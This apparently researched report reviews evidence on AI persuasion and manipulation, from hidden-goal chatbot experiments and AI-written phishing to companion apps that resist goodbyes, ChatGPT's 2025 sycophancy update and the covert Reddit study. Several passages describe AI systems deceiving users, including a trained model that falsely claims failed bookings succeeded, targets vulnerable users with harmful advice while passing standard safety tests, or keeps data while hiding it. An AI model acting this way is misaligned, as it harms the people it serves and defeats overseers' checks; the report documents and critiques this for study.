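Participants were also paid to take part, unlike a real campaign's audience. However, the newest models in the contests, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the best available in December 2026, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

The contests are also weak evidence about an assistant that someone uses every day. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with the same adviser. In one experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased trust in AI advisers more than in human advisers.

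Participants learned to distrust an AI that kept misleading them when they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an AI that had always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always argued for the right answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and it takes very little knowledge of the person.

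## Experiments in which a model is told or trained to manipulate

In the contests with skilled human persuaders, researchers told the AI to argue with facts and evidence. In other experiments, researchers have told a model to play on people's fear or guilt, or given it a goal to hide from the user, such as promoting a bad product. Chatbots with hidden goals have led many people to make worse choices, and few of those people noticed. Telling these chatbots to use manipulative tactics as well, which bypass a person's reasoning, has often made little difference.

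Models can also learn to manipulate when nobody asks them to. In one experiment, models trained to win users' approval learned to pick out the few users who would welcome harmful advice, while behaving well with everyone else. The users were simulated, and nobody seems to have repeated the result with real people.

### Hidden goals in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person made a choice about public policy, money or health. About two thirds of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them toward one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The remaining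 third read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

In the policy task, participants considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, and the stronger supplement carried more risk.

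The table combines the results from all three countries. "Changed sides" covers people who initially opposed the option that the AI or the cards promoted. "Became surer" covers everyone else and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Result | AI ordered to manipulate | AI with a hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
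| Policy: became surer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investment: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: became surer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became surer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The AI had smaller effects on what people did. In the investment task, participants could stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. About 61% of those who talked to the AI did so, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The AI did not significantly change how many people gave up part of a bonus to support a campaign or try a supplement.

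On health, the AI given only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at making people surer of their choice. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick rigidly to the information in its instructions. The cards were also unusually persuasive in this task, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

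### More tactics, but not always more influence

The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when they had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or vilifying a group of people. But telling the model to manipulate did not significantly increase its influence on people's policy views or on whether they signed a petition.

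Some tactics may have made people harder to persuade. Participants were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, such as the news media. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

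Telling the model to manipulate people increased its influence on some measures. In conversations about health, for example, 55% of people changed sides when the model was told to manipulate them and 41% when it was given only the hidden goal. The researchers didn't count tactics in these conversations, so it isn't clear that the tactics caused the difference.

The counts are approximate because another language model made them. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human readers only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Even so, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for such errors to explain.

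Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were mostly similar. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become surer of their views but more likely to take an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether AI manipulates Indian participants more or less easily than the others. A company that tested a chatbot only on British and American users could still misjudge its effects in India.

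### Choices with a wrong answer

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people choices with one good option and three bad ones. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker. The bad options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Their bad options were withdrawing, venting and blaming themselves.

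Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version tried to help them. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad options, and the third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: moved to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
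| Products: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for products. In that version, 35.8% of people moved to a bad option after talking to the helpful chatbot, and 62.3% did after talking to the one with a hidden goal. Either way, the hidden goal had a large effect and the list of tactics added almost nothing.

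Psychological knowledge may still have helped. The researchers told both manipulative chatbots to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. GPT-4o may also have learned the listed tactics from its training text, since advertisements and sales advice are full of them. Someone who wants to manipulate people with a chatbot may not need to know any psychology, because the model can supply it.

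The tactics made the manipulation easier to notice. In their feedback on the product conversations, 28.9% of participants who had talked to the chatbot with the list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked to the one without it. Fewer than 10% noticed anything in the conversations about emotional problems. Most people who talked to a manipulative chatbot still described it as helpful.

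All three chatbots, including the helpful one, received the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made the manipulation more effective.

The participants also had nothing to lose, because they were choosing for an imaginary shopper or someone with an imaginary problem. Real buyers might check whether a product exists before they pay for it. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to exploit, so the true rate of harm could be higher or lower than in the experiment. The comparison between the chatbots is still informative, because all the participants faced equally low stakes.

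### Advertisements inside the answers

A chatbot's hidden goal can be as ordinary as selling something. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. As people typed, it inferred their interests, personality and demographic details, and used these in its advertising. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the plan might include a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

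The researchers asked 179 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks without telling them that the experiment was about advertising. About a third saw no advertisements, a third saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw ones labelled "Sponsored". Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and half used the more capable GPT-4o.

About half of the people whose advertisements were labelled didn't notice any advertising. Between 67% and 88% of people who received advertisements noticed that the chatbot mentioned products, but many took the mentions for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the links to advertisers were sources, which made the answers seem better researched. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements did.

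The advertisements sometimes made the answers worse. One user asked for help with a job application, and the chatbot wrote a letter in which the applicant praised the design program Canva. Two of the researchers write in Inside Retail that the advertisements reduced the chatbot's performance by 3% to 4% on many tasks. When participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, many called it manipulative.

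Tang and colleagues had no group that saw untailored advertisements, so their results don't show whether the profiles helped. A chatbot that recommended the same app to everyone might have gone equally unnoticed. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure what people bought, and only seven participants clicked on any link.

The test may have made the advertising too easy to detect, because the chatbot mentioned a product whenever it was even remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation on average. People might be less likely to notice a single recommendation in a month of good advice.

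### Phishing

Clicking a link is better evidence of influence than giving an opinion about an imaginary product. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of 101 people clicked a link in a phishing email. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing information or opening something harmful, but the links in this experiment were harmless.

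| Email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI after research on the recipient | 54% |
| Written by AI in the same way, with human help | 56% |

The AI's profiles of the recipients were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. But the human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, adapted only to the interests of students and researchers, and it worked just as well. This suggests that detailed knowledge of each recipient added little to a message that suited the group. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

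The AI's main advantage was its low cost. A single email can suit 25 people from the same university, but a criminal targeting thousands of very different people would need many versions. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times more profitable.

A newer test found a much lower click rate. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested nine AI-written phishing emails on 108 older Americans, and about 11% of them clicked. The two results aren't directly comparable, because participants in the first test were mostly connected to universities and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The second test didn't include human-written messages for comparison.

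Researchers can't ethically test manipulative messages on unsuspecting people with real money at risk. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study that asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, partly because testing the emails on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns. A message that looks trustworthy to a volunteer may still fail with someone who is busy or who calls the supposed sender. Even if someone clicks a link, they may not hand over a password.

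### Training a model to persuade

A persuader can also train a model to be more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a small Llama model by having 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect on readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to favour the more convincing of two arguments made no significant difference.

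Texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than a neutral text, although GPT-4 had been persuasive in live debates. The two results don't contradict each other, because reading a prepared text is different from debating. Dalmiere and colleagues tailored every AI text to its reader, so they can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of training.

In all these cases, somebody wanted the model to influence people. A company might instead train its chatbot to please users, which sounds harmless.

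### How training for approval can produce manipulation

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These ratings cost the company almost nothing, and a model that earns better ratings may keep more customers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn from these ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps.

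1. The model talked to a large number of simulated users. Another language model played each user, following a written description of the person's situation.
2. The simulated users rated the model's replies.
3. The training software adjusted the model to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model talked to more simulated users, and the process continued until the ratings stopped improving.

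Some simulated users rewarded the model for bad behaviour, though nobody told it to manipulate anyone. In conversations that resembled therapy, these users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage such habits.

In another test, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from making the trip. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme opinions.

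In these first tests, all the simulated users could be won over in this way. This is realistic for the booking, because no user could see that it had failed, but not for therapy, where many people want honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Most had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rewarded sensible advice. The rest, whom the researchers called "gameable", mostly seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour.

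Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give sensible advice to the others. This also happened when the gameable users were not directly described as gullible.

### Why the model singles people out

Some invented approval rates show why training can lead to this.

| What the model does | Approval from the gameable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
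|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful habits | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, so training soon eliminates that behaviour. Encouraging only the gameable users raises overall approval by just 1.2 percentage points, but training rewards any improvement. A model that can tell the two groups apart will therefore tend to treat them differently.

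The strategy's success depends on how well the model can tell gameable users from others. In this example, encouraging a gameable user raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, while encouraging anyone else lowers it by 70. The strategy therefore increases the average chance of approval only when used on people who are more than 54% likely to be gameable. Because just 2% of users are gameable, the model would need a clue that is about 57 times as common among them as among other users.

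Simulated users can easily supply such a clue, because a language model wrote their backgrounds to suggest particular traits. Real people's traits are harder to infer. In the tests on real ChatGPT histories, for example, a program could barely distinguish people with symptoms of depression from those without. But an assistant that remembers months of conversation might learn that a certain user welcomes bad advice without inferring any general trait.

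### Safeguards that missed the problem

The targeted manipulation was hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats other users.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

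Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training often helped, but it could also change the form of the manipulation. In the booking test, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and more often nudged users to give up the trip, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

The researchers also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not show what produced the advice, but it could mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

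### Has anyone repeated this with real people?

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model. All these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat with a current leading model or with real users. Williams and colleagues say a test with real users would be expensive and might be unethical, since it would involve encouraging people to harm themselves.

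In an experiment by Wen and colleagues with real people, training for human approval taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the idea that training for approval can reward models for misleading people. It doesn't test whether a model would single out the most vulnerable people, because models usually know nothing about the individuals who evaluate them.

Tests with simulated users can overstate how often a model manipulates people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies that used manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal. They think the shares probably rose because simulated users converse differently from real people.

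The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, provided that some users reward harmful behaviour and the model can recognise those users. It provides little evidence of how common such manipulation is in real products.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the first condition. The researchers, based at Meta, examined three collections of people's choices between AI answers. People slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user. In one collection, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

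Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was often right. When users made unjustified moral claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in votes collected from an open website, but people in a dataset covering five countries slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Real people therefore seem to reward flattery much less consistently than the gameable users in the simulation. These results are averages, so they can't rule out a small group who always reward it.

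Besides human approval, the problem could come from the AI judges that developers also use to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for admirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. They didn't mention flattery, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

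They then trained a small model with guides for 20 such qualities, and with opposing guides that discouraged them. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time after training with the first set and 36.9% after training with the second. The experiment shows how a well-meant instruction could produce flattery, but the effect was small even though the researchers had chosen qualities that seemed likely to encourage it. Twenty qualities chosen at random had mixed effects.

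### Flattery from a model that knows its user

A model can use information about someone's beliefs to predict what that person would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each inviting the model to agree with something it should have questioned. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase seems to come from the match between the profile and the message.

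The effect varied greatly between models. It was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller, between 2.4 and 3.5 points, when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the most open-minded users.

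Personalisation can make a model more or less deferential, depending on the task. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with and without descriptions of invented users. With a description, the models generally offered more emotional support. When users asked for personal advice, the models also became more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem, often by relating the problem to the user's traits. In debates, however, they became more open to the user's opinion.

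The researchers also had one model defend a position through ten rounds of argument with a simulated opponent. The model gave up its position significantly more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience than when the opponent used generic arguments. A model that gives fairly independent advice may therefore still give in easily during an argument, which could matter to someone who treats a chatbot as a friend and argues with it about a conspiracy theory.

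These experiments measured what models wrote, not how it affected people. Kelley and Riedl cite research by Cheng and colleagues which found that flattering answers made people more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. Together, the findings suggest a plausible way personalisation could lead to harm, but they come from separate studies. None of these experiments gave real people a chatbot that flattered them based on a profile and then measured what they did.

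People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one more flattering than the other. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to flattery, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Participants rated the two chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable. Heavy flattery is easier to spot. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was too flattering.

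A warning might not fully protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation of a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be choosing its answers to confirm what the user already thinks. If the chatbot flatters too much, the user quickly becomes suspicious and discounts what it says, but moderate flattery can still convince the user of something false, because each confirming answer might be honest. Real people may be more stubborn or more careless than this simulated user.

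## Cases from products, platforms and influence campaigns

Most experiments on manipulation use simulated users or paid volunteers who have little to lose. Real-world cases show what companies and governments do with AI systems that understand people. They seldom show how common a practice is, because they come to light through leaks, complaints and one-off investigations. They also seldom show whether the practice worked, because there is usually no comparison group.

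### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and the company began to withdraw it the following Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

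OpenAI traces the problem to training, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69 if user ratings count for 30% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 if they count for 40%.

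OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had encouraged the flattery, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and launched the update.

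In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out the users who would welcome harmful advice. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that GPT-4o did this. The company says saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

The explanation also comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company published no figures on how much more the model flattered people or what people did as a result.

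### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps to farewells such as "I think I'll log off now". GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before saying goodbye.

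Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4% of cases. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming to need the user and hinting that there was more to say.

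The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
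|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

News reports repeated the paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, measured by number of messages. The increase is so large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterward. The most effective tactic kept people for less than 90 seconds longer. It also carried the least risk of losing users, since it did not make people significantly more likely to want to quit.

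The hint at something unsaid kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who wrote again, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. One person whose arm the companion had grabbed offered to come back after eight in the evening.

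These tactics require no knowledge of the individual. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had only four messages to work with, and in a third experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The apps exploited people's general dislike of being rude and their curiosity about what has been left unsaid.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arose. Developers may have asked for it, or training for engagement may have rewarded it. Role-play could also explain some of it, since Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and one written as a jealous lover will probably object when someone leaves.

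The 37.4% is a share of farewells, and most conversations end without one. In real records from two other chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. If people on the five apps say goodbye about as often, between 4% and 9% of conversations would include such a reply. The share could be much higher among the most devoted users, because people said goodbye more often in long conversations.

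### Advertisements chosen from conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help decide which posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In the company's example, which The Independent quotes, someone who chats about hiking may start to see recommendations related to hiking.

Fortune (2025) reported that users would not be able to opt out, that Meta would ignore earlier conversations, and that Britain, the European Union and South Korea would be exempt at first. Meta also says it will not use sensitive topics to target advertisements, and iAfrica lists religion, sexual orientation, politics, health and ethnicity among them. The list doesn't include debt, bereavement or the end of a marriage, which could matter more to someone trying to find out when a person is vulnerable. By early 2026 more than 36 consumer groups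 had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026).

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far.

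To select ads in ChatGPT, one of OpenAI's models reads the conversation, infers what the user might want to buy, and writes a search query for a matching ad. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a user who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The model might search for shoes suited to a hiking trip, even though the user never connected the two subjects.

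If personalisation is on, the model can also use what OpenAI calls nonsensitive information from past conversations. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the other limits:

- Advertisements appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, with a label, and separately from the answer.
- They do not influence what ChatGPT answers.
- They do not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics.
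- Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, and never the chats or memories.
- Users can turn personalisation off, and it is not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Accounts differ on whether ad personalisation is on by default. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported that when the test began, OpenAI used past chats unless people opted out. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported that people would see a choice before personalised ads began. In October, Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* again described a setting that people have to switch off. The rules may vary between countries.

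OpenAI also infers things about individual users to protect them. It shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18. To estimate a user's age, it may combine their stated age with other clues, such as the subjects they discuss and the times of day they are active.

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether an advertisement has a label. To find out whether advertising affects the answers, researchers would have to compare many answers with and without it. They can't see what the system infers about a user. An OpenAI researcher resigned when the advertisements arrived, and AdExchanger quotes her warning that people's intimate conversations could be used to manipulate them in ways nobody has the tools to understand or prevent.

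There is little public evidence that knowing the individual makes these advertisements work better. OpenAI reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent, but not how many customers would have bought anyway or how well the advertisements would have worked without personalisation. Samantha Jacobson, who runs partnerships for the company's advertising business, told an industry audience that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do. Her view is consistent with the largest persuasion experiment, in which a profile of the person added little to the persuasive effect of a conversation. It also suits OpenAI, which has promised not to give advertisers detailed personal data.

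Unlike the chatbot in the laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's does not weave products into its answers. But in September 2026 the company started to test "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that people can talk to after they click on an advertisement. A business sponsors the agent, so the user is having a sales conversation. In the experiments on political persuasion, a conversation was considerably more persuasive than a written message, even without a profile of the person.

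### An assistant that notes which nudges work

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people have since downloaded it. Muse can read messages and emails, run errands and give reminders. *TIME* magazine looked into what Muse records about its users, and Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* summarises the findings, which Meta did not dispute.

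Muse updates its profile of each user every hour. A profile can cover the people in the user's life, including those who have never used Muse, along with how they met and what they have quarrelled about. It can also contain goals the user never stated and notes on which prompts are likely to work. One internal example suggests that a user may respond better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

That note contains a different kind of knowledge from the profiles in most experiments. Researchers usually gave a model someone's age, politics or personality, and the model had to infer what would persuade that person. An assistant that sends daily reminders can try different approaches and see which ones the person acts on. It can do this without a theory of the person's character, and its predictions should improve with practice. No published experiment seems to have tested how much influence such a record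 adds over months.

A nudge at ten in the evening may simply help someone who has asked for help going to the gym. Meta says it does not share Muse's data with its advertising system. But Muse's instructions allow agents to pass on lessons from individual users, including which types of nudge are persuasive, once the company has removed identifying details. In this way, knowledge of individuals can become general knowledge about how to influence people. When Muse reached Britain on 24 November, retailers and travel companies such as Sainsbury's and easyJet had signed up to let customers shop through it, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

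Users may not know how much Muse has seen. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a private messaging app. She said she had never given it access to other apps, but it had apparently read the notifications on her phone. If users ask Muse to forget something, it may still keep the original message, and its instructions tell it not to draw attention to this.

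There is no evidence that Muse has used any of this to get people to act against their own interests, and nobody has published a measure of how well its nudges work.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the people involved. They were testing how well an outsider could persuade people using only what they post in public. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta".

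*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's draft summary, describes three kinds of AI comment, which the team assigned to posts at random. For the first, the models were given only the post. For the second, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each kind, the system drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of typically about 15 minutes.

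| Comments written by | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Rank among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th percentile |
| AI without them | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th percentile |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th percentile |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | |

News reports concentrated on the gap between AI and humans. The gap between the first two rows is more relevant to profiling, and it is only 1.2 percentage points. With roughly 160 posts in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points in favour of the untailored comments to 10 points in favour of the tailored ones, so the experiment can't show whether the guessed traits helped. The summary also doesn't include how many guesses were right.

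The comparison with humans probably favours the AI, because the human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, while each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. The comparison with regular users is fairer, and the AI still did better than nearly all of them. But the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because they were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the results would overstate the AI's success. A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed, on a forum where people come to have their views challenged.

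In some comments, the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A claim to have lived through something can carry more weight than an argument, whoever is reading. The summary doesn't separate these comments from the rest, so nobody can tell how many of the deltas they earned. The researchers said no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI.

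The team told the forum's moderators only afterwards. It apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. Its members had read each comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators said that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but that the team had switched to personalised ones without approval.

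The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It refused the moderators' request to block publication, saying this was outside its powers, the risks were minimal and the findings were important. Reddit then threatened legal action. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" in a statement quoted in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. The university later said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish, so the results have never gone through peer review.

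The case is the clearest evidence that an outsider can profile strangers from their public posts and argue with them unnoticed. A small academic team did it with models that anyone could use in 2024.

### The GoLaxy documents

A government could do the same with far more people and data. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed that papers had leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that analyses public opinion for businesses and the state. The university published nearly 400 pages the following month in an archive called *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the papers seem to have come from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

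In the documents, GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. It says its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can follow individuals' arguments on social media, target them with messages and quickly answer their objections. The Record describes messages aimed at individuals' psychological weaknesses.

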